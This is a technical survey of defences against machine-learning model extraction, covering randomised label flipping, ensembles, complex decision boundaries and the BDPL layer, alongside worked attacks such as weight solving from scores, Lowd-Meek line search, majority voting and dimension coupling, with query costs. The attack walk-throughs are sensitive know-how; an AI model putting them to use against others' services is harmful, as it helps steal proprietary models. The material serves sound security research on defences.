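# Randomised answers, ensembles and complex decision boundaries as defences against model extraction

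## Model extraction and what these defences try to change

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its internals. The model under attack is the target, and the attacker's copy is the clone. Extraction became a practical problem when companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML began to sell predictions over the internet for a fraction of a cent each. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, and described what a thief would gain. A thief with a clone no longer has to pay for predictions. The clone may also reveal facts about the target's training data. A spammer who clones a spam filter can study it offline for as long as necessary before sending anything.

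One family of defences keeps the service open to everyone and makes its answers harder to learn from. The owner may randomise the answers, spread the decision over many randomly trained classifiers, or choose a model with an intricate decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. What such a defence achieves depends on the attacker's goal.

### The extraction game

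Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, describe the attack as a game. A server holds a secret model f\* from a publicly known class F, such as all linear classifiers over 64 features. The attacker may send up to q inputs of any kind, and the server returns f\*(x) for each input x. The attacker then outputs a clone f̂ and wins if Err(f̂) ≤ ε, with the error measure Err and the threshold ε fixed in advance. An attack is an ε-extraction of complexity q and confidence γ if it wins with probability at least γ whichever member of F the server holds. An attack's query complexity is the number of queries it needs to reach a stated error.

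Much hangs on the choice of Err. For a halfspace, a linear two-class classifier that answers with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the usual choice is the geometric error: the distance between the target's weight vector and the clone's, after scaling both to length one. The scaling is there because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so nobody can recover the length of w from labels. (A constant term fits into this scheme as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.)

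Other models are compared by their answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, separates accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, from fidelity, which is agreement with the target, whether the target is right or wrong. If a two-class target and its clone are each right on 90 of 100 inputs but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20 inputs, so the clone has the same accuracy as the target but a fidelity of only 80%. That is good enough for a thief who wants to resell predictions, but not for one who wants to know which messages a particular filter lets through.

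A fidelity figure also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on held-out test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. When they copied multiclass models from labels, the clones agreed with the targets more often on the test data than on the uniform inputs, apparently because ordinary inputs lay far from the targets' decision boundaries.

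Attackers also differ in what the service returns to them and how they obtain their inputs. Some services return a confidence score with each prediction, typically a probability for every class. Under label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. In passive learning, the inputs are a sample drawn before the attacker sees any answers, whereas in query synthesis the attacker invents each input using the answers so far.

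A one-dimensional case shows how much this second freedom helps. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the target answers −1 below some threshold and +1 above it. A passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε random inputs to locate the threshold to within ε, or roughly a thousand for ε = 0.001. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval needs ten. For halfspaces in d dimensions, the passive learner needs about d/ε inputs and the attacker about d·log(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors and under some assumptions about the data distribution.

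Query synthesis is a branch of active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any query-synthesis learner is already an extraction attack, with the same query complexity, because the server labels the examples. To show that this matters in practice, they ran a published query-synthesis algorithm against a halfspace trained on images of handwritten digits, with 64 features and label-only access. It reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ or less in 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's price. For some model classes, however, an active learner needs about as many labels as a passive one.

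### Solving for the weights when scores are visible

The simplest attack applies when the service shows scores. A logistic regression, one of the most common linear classifiers, computes t = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β and outputs the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The attacker can recover t from p, since t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant β, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them if no equation follows from the others. With two features, this condition holds when the three inputs do not lie on a line.

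Let the secret model have w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −2 and β = 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8808 | 2.0 | w₁ + β = 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = −2, so the attacker has recovered the model, apart from any error from rounding the scores.

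Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on a set of public two-class data sets. It needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the clones agreed with their targets on every input tested. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch, and the number needed does not grow with the amount of training data. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues had already noted in *Classifier Evasion* that D + 1 queries are enough to recover a linear classifier from its scores, where D is the number of features.

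### Finding the boundary from labels alone

Hiding a model's scores does not stop every extraction attack. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, published one that does not use scores. It needs one input from each class to start with, then finds points on the decision boundary and measures distances from them.

The same secret model now returns only a label, which is "positive" when 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The attacker knows that (1, 0) is positive and (−1, 1) is negative. The attacker first turns the positive input into the negative one, one feature at a time, until the label changes. It changes after the first feature, because (−1, 0) is negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) differ only in x₁ but have different labels, and Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. The input with the larger x₁ is positive, so w₁ is positive. Only the ratios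 between weights matter, so the attacker sets w₁ = 1.

The attacker then bisects the line segment between the two inputs of the pair by querying the midpoint, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Each query halves the uncertainty, and the search converges on x₁ = −0.333, where the boundary crosses the line x₂ = 0. The attacker then moves x₁ one unit further into the negative side, to −1.333. With w₁ set to 1, the score at that point is exactly 1 lower than at the boundary.

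Each remaining weight now takes one line search. Starting at (−1.333, 0), the attacker changes x₂ in growing steps until the label flips, then bisects to locate the flip at x₂ = −0.75. A change of −0.75 in x₂ made up a shortfall of 1, so w₂ = 1/(−0.75) = −1.333. The first crossing point gives the constant as 0.333. The clone (1, −1.333, 0.333) is the secret model divided by 1.5, so their labels match on every input. If even a very large change in a feature doesn't flip the label, the attacker sets that feature's weight to zero. Lowd and Meek prove that the procedure finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε in a polynomial number of queries.

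Hiding the scores forces the attacker to make more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries with the line search to extract models that equation solving had extracted with 41, fifty times as many. That is still a small number, and an attacker who sees only labels can do better than the line search. In tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the line search used 1,879 queries on the 64-feature digits classifier and had a geometric error of 0.665, far worse than the 900-query attack on the same data. Lowd and Meek did not design the line search to minimise that error, so the comparison somewhat favours the newer method.

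### Two assumptions and two ways to break them

Both attacks rely on the service giving the same, correct answer every time it receives the same input. Bisection is especially vulnerable to wrong answers because it never rechecks earlier ones. If the first midpoint in the example, (0, 0), returns "negative" instead of "positive", the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary, every later answer is "positive", and the search settles on x₁ = 0. Stepping back one unit and searching along x₂ then gives a flip at −0.5 and a weight of −2 instead of the correct −1.333. The single wrong label causes a geometric error of about 0.27. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore treat the Lowd-Meek attack as usable only without noise. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question.

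Randomising the answers removes this first assumption, but it may not remove the threat, because an attacker can ask the same question many times and take the majority answer.

The second assumption is that the boundary has a simple form and that the attacker knows what it is. Three numbers describe a straight line in the plane, so three equations are enough to determine it. The attacker can go from "the label flipped after 0.75" to "the weight is 1/0.75" only because a straight boundary has the same slope everywhere. On a curved boundary, the same measurement applies only near the point where it was taken, and a search along a line that crosses the boundary three times will find only one crossing.

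A more complex model therefore takes more queries to copy, but its complexity does not make copying impossible. When they could see the model's scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the clone matched its target on more than 99.9% of inputs. When they could see only labels, copying their networks took 108,200 queries on average for 99.16% agreement on test data. The attacker also does not need to know the model's type beforehand, because they can try several guesses against one set of recorded answers and keep the clone that fits best.

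This division of defences comes from *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017). The paper describes an overlap between machine learning and digital watermarking, the practice of hiding a faint pattern in an image or recording so that its owner can later prove where it came from. A watermark detector labels a signal "marked" or "unmarked", which makes it a two-class classifier. To forge the mark, an attacker must work out the hidden pattern by querying the detector, and the methods for doing so closely resemble Lowd and Meek's. Researchers in the two fields had developed similar defences without noticing one another's work.

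Quiring and colleagues list three defences under randomisation. The first is an ensemble, a set of classifiers that serves as one model, with each member trained on a random subset of the data. The second is the random subspace method, which gives each member a random subset of the features. The third is a watermark detector that answers arbitrarily in a band around the boundary. Their complex-boundary group contains non-linear models, combinations of different kinds of classifier, and watermark detectors with fractal or deliberately dented boundaries. Stateful analysis, a separate group, leaves the answers unchanged and checks for suspicious sequences of queries.

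They judge that randomisation obstructs simple attacks and forces attackers to use more thorough ones, but doesn't rule out success. They also say that the long-term protection from complex boundaries is often unclear, because an attacker can still approximate the boundary. The grouping of these defences is loose, since a voting ensemble with randomly trained members may give repeatable answers once training is over. In that case, the randomness affects the shape of the boundary, and bisection works as before.

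Randomised answers, ensembles and complex decision boundaries are preventive defences against model stealing. Oliynyk and colleagues, who reviewed more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences, distinguish prevention, which should stop or weaken an attack, from detection, which only tells the owner that someone is stealing the model or has already stolen it. The most common defences they found were perturbing outputs and monitoring queries. They also found that attackers can fool many of the published defences, and that others work only under specific conditions.

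### Query cost, the ceiling on fidelity, and loss to honest users

The value of a defence depends on three quantities. The first is how many more queries the attacker needs to reach the same error when the defence is in place. This increase has to be weighed against the price of a query. If a defence makes the nine-cent attack require a hundred times as many queries, the attack costs nine dollars.

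A defence may also cap fidelity, the clone's level of agreement with the original model, so that no attacker can exceed the cap with any number of queries. This is a much stronger property and is hard to establish by experiment. When a clone stops improving at 90%, the defence may have imposed a limit, or the attacker may have used the wrong method. The only way to tell is to test an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. If a different method gets past 90%, the defence had blocked only one particular attack.

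The third quantity is the loss to honest users. A service that answered every two-class query at random would be impossible to copy, but it would also be useless to its customers. For a defence that alters labels, the natural measure of this loss is the flip probability ρ(x), the chance that the defended model labels input x differently from the undefended model. The loss depends on ρ(x) at the inputs honest users send.

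This last quantity limits the other two. If a defence rarely changes the answers to ordinary inputs, an attacker who has such inputs can send them, collect labels that are nearly all correct, and train a clone by passive learning. For halfspaces without noise, this takes about d/ε queries, compared with d·log(1/ε) for query synthesis. With 64 features and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 6,400 queries instead of roughly 300. So a defence that is harmless to customers can remove the advantage of query synthesis, but it is hard to see how it could do more for a model as simple as a halfspace. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, after breaking one such defence with passive learning, suggest that there may be no "free lunch" and that preventing extraction could require giving up some accuracy.

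### Why resistance to evasion is a different property

Much of the work on randomised and complex classifiers concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters an input until the classifier gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message to pass a filter. Quiring and colleagues describe evasion as damaging the integrity of the predictions and extraction as damaging the confidentiality of the model. To extract a model, the attacker must learn its decision boundary, whereas one misclassified input is enough for evasion.

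Lowd and Meek's attack belongs to the literature on evasion, although later work on extraction adopted it. They aimed to find a message that passes the filter with as few changes as possible, and they say that the adversary does not need a perfect model of the classifier. One of their results shows that extraction can be much harder than evasion. When every feature is yes-or-no, such as whether a word occurs in an email, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Yet a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Nelson and colleagues report that extraction is also strictly harder than evasion for classifiers in which one of the two classes occupies a convex region (one without dents or holes), whereas for linear classifiers the two need equally many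 queries.

Resistance to evasion implies resistance to extraction if resistance means needing many queries. An attacker with a good clone can search it offline for an input that evades the classifier, so a classifier that takes very many queries to evade must also take very many to extract. But resistance to evasion can also mean that the attacker has to change the input a great deal, and this does not make the model harder to extract. Suppose the malicious input in the two-feature example lies a hundred units from the boundary. Evasion then requires a large change however well the attacker knows the model, but the attacker can still copy the model with three queries if the scores are visible.

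Randomness can also hinder evasion more than extraction. An altered input has to fool the classifier on a single random draw, and the attacker may have no second chance if it fails. Someone building a clone can collect thousands of answers and average out the noise.

Quiring and colleagues mention that the complex-boundary classifiers in their comparison were originally designed to withstand evasion by attackers who already had a surrogate, a working copy of the model. Tests of that kind start after extraction has succeeded, so they don't measure how many queries the copy took or how closely it matched the original.

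## Flipping answers at random with a fixed probability

The simplest way to randomise a two-class model's answers is to flip some of them at random. For each query x, the server computes the model's label f\*(x), then returns the other label with probability ρ. This probability is the same for every input, and each flip is independent of the others. ρ must be below 0.5, because at 0.5 the answers carry no information about the model, and above 0.5 anyone can recover the information by reversing every label.

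Eidem and Jacobson (2018), in *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers*, propose a milder version of this defence for services that label data such as images. For a small share of queries, the service would replace the true label with one close to it. Their text is a technical disclosure, a short document that puts an invention on the public record.

A single wrong label sends plain bisection to the wrong interval, so a 20-step search ends in the right one only 12% of the time at ρ = 0.1. Noise also stops the attack that copied the 64-feature digits classifier in 900 queries. That attack discards every candidate that contradicts an answer, so one wrong label can make it discard the secret model itself. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) left the same algorithm out of its noisy tests because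 it failed with even small amounts of noise. But an attacker who expects noise will use a different method.

### Asking each question many times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an attacker can overcome any fixed flip probability ρ below one half by repeating queries. Their result applies to any query-synthesis attack that needs q queries without noise and fails with probability at most δ. The attacker runs the same attack but sends each input r times and treats the most frequent label as the answer.

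Among r answers to one input, the expected number of correct ones is r(1 − ρ), which is more than r/2. The vote can go wrong only if the actual number falls to r/2 or below. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, puts the probability of that at no more than

exp(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8).

The attacker chooses r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ), which brings this probability down to δ/q. There are q votes, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most δ. If they all go right, the original attack has received the same labels that an undefended server would have sent, and it then fails with probability at most δ. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the total number of queries is

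8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ).

For ρ = 0.4, q = 900 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200 and the logarithm is about 9.8. The attacker sends each input 1,960 times, or about 1.76 million queries in all, for a 90% chance of success. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per query, that costs $176. Other flip probabilities, with the same q and δ, give these figures:

| ρ | Repeats per input | Total queries | Price |
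|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 123 | 110,000 | $11 |
| 0.25 | 314 | 282,000 | $28 |
| 0.4 | 1,960 | 1.76 million | $176 |
| 0.45 | 7,839 | 7.05 million | $705 |

These are loose upper bounds. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee here with a quarter of the repeats. The number of repeats depends very little on how hard the model is to copy. If q were a thousand times larger, the attacker would need 3,341 repeats per input at ρ = 0.4 instead of 1,960. Only the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² can make the number of repeats very large, and it does so only when ρ is so close to one half that the service is nearly useless.

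The proof also covers flip probabilities ρ that depend on the input, provided that the largest stays below one half. It assumes fresh noise each time a query is repeated.

### Learning without repeats

Voting wastes queries because the attacker makes enough of them to be almost certain of each label before moving on to the next. Chen and colleagues published a method for halfspaces, which they call dimension coupling, that needs fewer queries.

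Its core is a procedure for the two-dimensional case, where the attacker needs to find the direction of the weight vector, which is a point on a circle. The attacker starts by giving every direction the same probability. They then choose a query for which the two answers are equally likely under the current probabilities. They multiply the probability of every direction that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − ρ), and the probability of every other direction by 2ρ. After enough rounds, they take the most probable direction. With ρ = 0, the factors are 2 and 0, and the procedure is ordinary bisection.

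At ρ = 0.4, a correct answer multiplies the probability of the true direction by 1.2 and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.8. A wrong answer in bisection would reduce that probability to zero, but here later answers make up the loss. In a typical run of ten answers, six are right and four are wrong, which multiplies the probability by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22. The attacker does not need to be certain of any single label, so they can make each query wherever they are most unsure, and the evidence from different inputs adds up.

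To find the direction to within ε with failure probability δ, bisection with majority votes needs on the order of log(1/ε) · (log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) queries. The procedure of Chen and colleagues needs on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ), so the attacker makes the log(1/δ) queries for confidence once instead of at every step.

For d features, the attacker solves d − 1 problems of this kind. They first find the direction of the weight vector's projection onto the plane of the first two axes. This direction replaces those two axes, and the attacker pairs it with the next axis, repeating the process until only one direction is left. The label of an input in a plane depends only on the weight vector's projection onto that plane, so the rest of the weight vector does not affect the search. The total number of queries is within a constant factor of the best possible.

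The paper's simulations compared dimension coupling with the version that repeats queries and takes majority votes, using 1,000 features and flip probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. For the same number of queries, dimension coupling's error was ten times smaller at the lowest flip probability and a thousand times smaller at the highest.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then ran dimension coupling against the digits classifier. At ρ = 0.4, it reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ or less in 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. That is about a fiftieth of the 1.76 million queries in the voting bound, but the bound is a worst-case guarantee and the 36,546 is a measurement.

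It is also forty times the 900 queries, costing nine cents, that extraction to the same error took without noise. The 900-query attack used a different algorithm, so the factor of forty reflects both the noise and the change of algorithm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the Lowd-Meek line search used 2.62 times as many queries on this data set as noise-free dimension coupling needed for an error of 0.01, which puts dimension coupling at about 717 queries. Each halving of the error should take one more query in each of the 63 planes, so an error of 10⁻⁴ would need roughly 1,140 queries without noise. On that estimate, the noise alone multiplied the number of queries by about 32.

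An increase of about this size is unavoidable. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a label that is wrong with probability 0.4 carries at most 0.029 bits of information, compared with one bit for a reliable label, so even an ideal attacker needs about 34 times as many labels. The defence therefore does make extraction more expensive, but a 34-fold increase only raises the cost from nine cents to about three dollars. At ρ = 0.1, where one answer in ten is wrong, the unavoidable increase is less than twofold.

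Dimension coupling uses ρ in its calculations, but the server doesn't disclose ρ. If the server draws fresh noise for each query, the attacker can easily estimate ρ to within about 0.03 by sending one input 1,000 times and counting how often the rarer label comes back.

### Making the noise repeatable

The server can defend against voting by always giving the same input the same answer, right or wrong. It could store every input with the answer it gave. To avoid this storage, it could instead compute a secret hash of the input, a number that looks random but never changes for that input, and flip the label whenever the number falls in a range that covers a share ρ of all values. An attacker who sends the same input a thousand times then learns nothing more than the first answer revealed. The proof above no longer applies because it assumes that the repeats are independent.

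The attacker can still take a majority vote over the answers to different, nearby inputs. Against the one-dimensional threshold model, for example, they can send a thousand different numbers between 0.4995 and 0.5005 instead of sending 0.5 a thousand times. Unless the threshold lies in that range, the undefended model gives them all the same label. The hash determines each flip separately, so the majority answer is almost certainly correct.

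For halfspaces, an even simpler trick is to rescale the input. Chen and colleagues note that the length of x has no effect on its label, because x, 2x and 3x all lie on the same side of a boundary through the origin. The three inputs have different hashes, so whether to flip the answer is decided separately for each. If the model has a constant term or the service limits the range of the features, the attacker can make tiny changes to the input instead. Dimension coupling should lose little in either case, since its queries change with the attacker's beliefs and it seldom needs to repeat an input exactly.

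The server could round inputs before hashing them, so that the answers to nearby inputs are either all flipped or all left unchanged. The attacker would then have to space the inputs more widely. If the rounding is coarse enough to make this difficult, whole regions of the input space get wrong labels, and a customer whose inputs fall in one of them always gets wrong answers.

Learning theorists studied essentially this problem long before companies sold predictions. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) consider a learner who receives random inputs, each independently mislabelled with probability ρ. An attacker who never sends the same input twice receives such data, whether the noise is fresh or repeatable.

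Consider a candidate clone that differs from the secret model on a share e of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the clone is wrong and the label is not flipped, with probability e(1 − ρ), or because the clone is right and the label is flipped, with probability (1 − e)ρ. The sum is

ρ + e(1 − 2ρ).

A perfect clone disagrees with a share ρ of the labels, and every worse clone disagrees with more. So the attacker can pick the candidate that disagrees least, if the sample is large enough to show the difference. At ρ = 0.4, a perfect clone disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a clone that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 41%.

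Telling a disagreement rate of 40% from one of 41% takes many examples. Angluin and Laird show that, with N candidates, 2/(ε²(1 − 2ρ)²) · ln(2N/δ) examples are enough to find one that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, ρ = 0.4 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 350,000 examples, compared with 336 without noise. Laird later found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The attacker doesn't need to know ρ, because they can estimate it from the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates.

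Halfspaces are an infinite class, so counting candidates does not work for them. Angluin and Laird report that the result extends to every class with a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class can produce. Halfspaces in d dimensions are such a class. The classes with a finite dimension are also exactly those that a learner can identify from a finite sample when there is no noise. Repeatable flips therefore increase the number of examples needed to train a clone from such a class, but they cannot limit how closely it approaches the undefended model.

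Even an attacker with enough data might have no practical way to use it, because the noise could make the computation too hard. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the candidate with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, such as those that accept a message when it contains every word on some list.

Ten years later, Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, removed most of this obstacle. He considered algorithms that use only estimated frequencies, such as how often an input has a positive first feature and a positive label, instead of individual examples. Noise distorts these frequencies in a predictable way. If the undefended model labels 70% of inputs positive, then at ρ = 0.4 the server will return "positive" for 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54% of them. The attacker can recover the original frequency by computing (0.54 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.7.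 Dividing by 0.2 makes any sampling error five times larger, so the attacker needs 25 times as many examples for the same precision, which is again the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

Kearns proves that any class such an algorithm can learn efficiently is also efficiently learnable with noise, for every ρ below one half. This result covered practically all the classes then known to be efficiently learnable, including halfspaces when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. An attacker can meet that condition by generating the inputs themselves.

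The notable exception was the class of parity functions, which answer whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Kearns proves that frequencies are not enough to learn them efficiently, and he knew of no efficient method that tolerates noise. But his learner receives random inputs, whereas an attacker can choose them. To test whether a given bit belongs to the hidden subset, the attacker sends a random input, then the same input with that bit changed, and notes whether the two answers differ. The comparison is right if the server flipped neither answer or both, which at ρ = 0.4 has probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The majority result over enough random pairs shows whether the bit belongs to the subset, without the attacker having to repeat an input.

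Even when the noise is repeatable, an attacker can learn a halfspace with fewer labels than passive learning needs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a modified version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm for training linear classifiers, that tolerates flip probabilities up to ρ and needs about d/(1 − 2ρ)² · log(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller factors. It draws inputs from a stream of random examples and requests labels for only some of them, so it doesn't rely on querying the same input repeatedly and taking a majority vote.

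### What honest users lose

Customers receive every flipped label. Averaging removes much of the noise for a thief, who wants the overall pattern of the answers, but a customer usually wants the answer to one particular question. If the undefended model is right 95% of the time, the service is right 86% of the time with ρ = 0.1 and only 59% with ρ = 0.4. The thief's clone approaches the undefended model's 95% accuracy, so it ends up more accurate than the service that customers pay for.

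If the noise is fresh for each query, customers can also repeat a question and take the majority answer. At ρ = 0.1, asking three times reduces the share of flipped answers from 10% to 2.8%, at three times the price. If the noise is repeatable, asking again doesn't help a customer with a single question, but an attacker can still reduce the effect of the noise by using many different inputs.

Repeatable noise limits how closely a copy can match the deployed service. Nobody can predict the flips without the secret hash, so even a perfect copy of the undefended model agrees with the service's answers on only a share 1 − ρ of inputs. At ρ = 0.1, a spammer's clone of a filter would mispredict the filter's answer on about one message in ten. But the owner has to flip one label in ten to cause that disagreement, so the filter also misclassifies messages for its own users.

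In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) account for this trade-off by comparing defences only at equal utility loss, which they define as the average discrepancy between the undefended and returned answers over an honest user's queries. They mainly study models that return numbers, where the server adds noise to the output. For a linear model with d features, independent noise raises the number of answers an attacker needs from d to about 1/ε, where ε is the expected squared error. This increase can be large when ε is small, but they still conclude that independent noise leaves a model easy to rebuild.

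They trace the weakness to the independence of the noise, because independent errors cancel in an average much faster than errors correlated over long runs of queries. For an attacker who uses nearest-neighbour averaging, they prove that such long-range dependence can make the clone's error fall very slowly as the number of queries grows. They recommend designing the perturbations around the queries and, where possible, the attacker's learning algorithm, whereas a server that flips each answer independently takes neither into account.

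With more than two classes, the server can give wrong answers more than half the time and an attacker can still recover the true label by repeating the query and taking the most frequent answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the true class can remain the most frequent if the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes. This requires 1 − ρ > ρ/(k − 1), or equivalently ρ < 1 − 1/k. In a model with ten classes and ρ = 0.6, the true class comes back 40% of the time and each of the others less than 7%. A Chernoff bound shows that 80 repeats per input are then enough to get all of 900 labels right with 95% probability. The bound for a two-class model at ρ = 0.4 requires far more repeats, even though that model gives customers fewer wrong answers.

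Near-true labels, as Eidem and Jacobson propose, harm customers less because the mistakes are smaller. But they may also concentrate the wrong answers on a single neighbouring class, and then the vote fails once ρ passes one half. A service that altered 2% of its answers would be far below that limit. If it used fresh noise each time, an attacker who asked every question seven times would get all 900 labels right with more than 99% probability, and the 6,300 queries would cost 63 cents.

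## Noise confined to inputs near the decision boundary

A spam filter that flips one label in ten at random will misclassify some messages that are obviously spam or obviously harmless. These errors annoy customers but barely hinder an attacker searching for the decision boundary, who learns almost nothing from such messages anyway. The owner could instead answer truthfully far from the boundary and randomly close to it. This should hurt the attacker more than the customers, provided that efficient attacks need queries close to the boundary and most customers' inputs lie far from it.

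### Where attackers and customers send their queries

Attacks that recover a model's weights from labels need queries near the decision boundary. Bisection moves its queries towards the boundary by design. In dimension coupling, the attacker queries the inputs whose labels they are least sure of, which are soon close to the boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes similar attacks on neural networks, which use inputs on the boundary, where the network's output is exactly zero. Earlier attacks of this type used inputs at which a single neuron's output is zero, but finding those inputs requires the network's raw output.

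An attacker who only wants a clone that gives similar answers doesn't need inputs near the decision boundary. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) copied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training networks on the labels the classifiers returned for submitted images. With 45,000 images from a related collection, a clone agreed with the most accurate target on 91.76% of test images. The paper also tested replacing some queries with images altered to lie near the clone's own boundary. In fifteen comparisons where the attacker had only computer-generated images, this lowered agreement nine times and raised it six times, always by less than four percentage points.

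The evidence about honest inputs is also mixed. Tests by Tramèr and colleagues suggested that ordinary inputs lie far from the boundary, but Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that a model's training inputs lie farther from its boundary than inputs it has never seen. Customers mostly send unseen inputs, so an owner who measures distances on the training data will underestimate how many honest queries the noise affects.

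### The random band in watermark detectors

A simple watermark detector computes the correlation between an image and a secret pattern, and answers "marked" if the result exceeds a threshold. An attacker can take an image close to the threshold, change one pixel at a time and note which changes flip the answer. Quiring and colleagues list among the defences a randomised detector that replaces the threshold with a band. If the band runs from 9 to 11, an image with a correlation of 12 is always "marked", one with 8 is always "unmarked", and one with 10 gets a random answer. A single answer inside the band therefore no longer shows the attacker how changing a pixel affected the correlation.

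However, for this detector the edges of the band run parallel to the original boundary. If the answers change abruptly at 11 from always "marked" to a coin toss, the attacker can search for the place where contradictory answers begin and measure from there. The owner can blur the edge by making "marked" gradually less likely as the correlation falls from 11 to 9. But then, with enough queries, the attacker can estimate the correlation from the share of "marked" answers among many similar images, even though the detector returns only labels.

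### How BDPL sets the zone and the flip probability

In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to prediction services. Their boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) sits between the model and the customer. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer than Δ to the decision boundary is in the sensitive zone.

A neural network's boundary has no simple formula for computing this distance, so the layer tests nearby inputs, or probes. Each probe changes one feature of the query by +Δ or −Δ, which gives 2d probes for d features. If the model labels any probe differently from the query, the query is sensitive. In the earlier two-feature model, 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, with Δ = 0.125, the input (0, 0) has a score of 0.5. No probe changes that score by more than 0.25, so the layer returns the true label. The input (−0.3, 0) has a score of 0.05, and the probe at (−0.425,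 0) has a negative score, so the layer treats the query as sensitive.

For a straight boundary, the test finds exactly the inputs within Δ if distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. If distance is Euclidean, it misses some of them, because the shortest path to the boundary usually changes many features at once. For a linear model with 100 equal weights, the probes detect only inputs within a Euclidean distance of Δ/10. The test is slowest for queries that get no noise, because the layer can stop at the first probe that changes the label but must otherwise run all of them. With 113 features, that means 226 extra runs of the model.

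For sensitive inputs, the layer uses randomised response, a survey technique that mixes random answers with true ones so that no single answer exposes the respondent. It flips the label with probability

ρ = ½ − √(e²ᵋ − 1) / (2 + 2eᵋ).

The parameter ε comes from differential privacy, a family of guarantees that limit how much a published answer can reveal, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Suppose an attacker has received the same answer to two sensitive inputs and had no prior idea of their true labels. The true labels match if the layer flipped neither answer or both, and they differ if it flipped exactly one. The odds of a match are therefore

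((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Zheng and colleagues require these odds to be no higher than eᵋ, and no lower than e⁻ᵋ when the two answers differ. Setting the expression above equal to eᵋ and solving for ρ gives the formula for the flip probability. Two values show its range:

| ε | √(e²ᵋ − 1) | 2 + 2eᵋ | ρ | Odds that matching answers mean matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.142 | 4.020 | 0.465 | 1.01 to 1 |
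| 1 | 2.528 | 7.437 | 0.160 | 2.72 to 1 |

The layer also stores each randomised answer for reuse, which prevents majority voting over repeats.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Zheng and colleagues' definition limits how much one pair of answers reveals about whether two labels are equal, but not how much many answers reveal together. It therefore does not support their claim that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they make. At ε = 0.01, about 53.5% of the answers on the positive side of the zone are "positive", compared with 46.5% on the negative side. If a small patch lies on one side, an attacker can tell which side with 95% probability by sending about 540 different inputs from it, which costs five cents at Amazon's price. Storing the answers does not prevent this, because no input is repeated.

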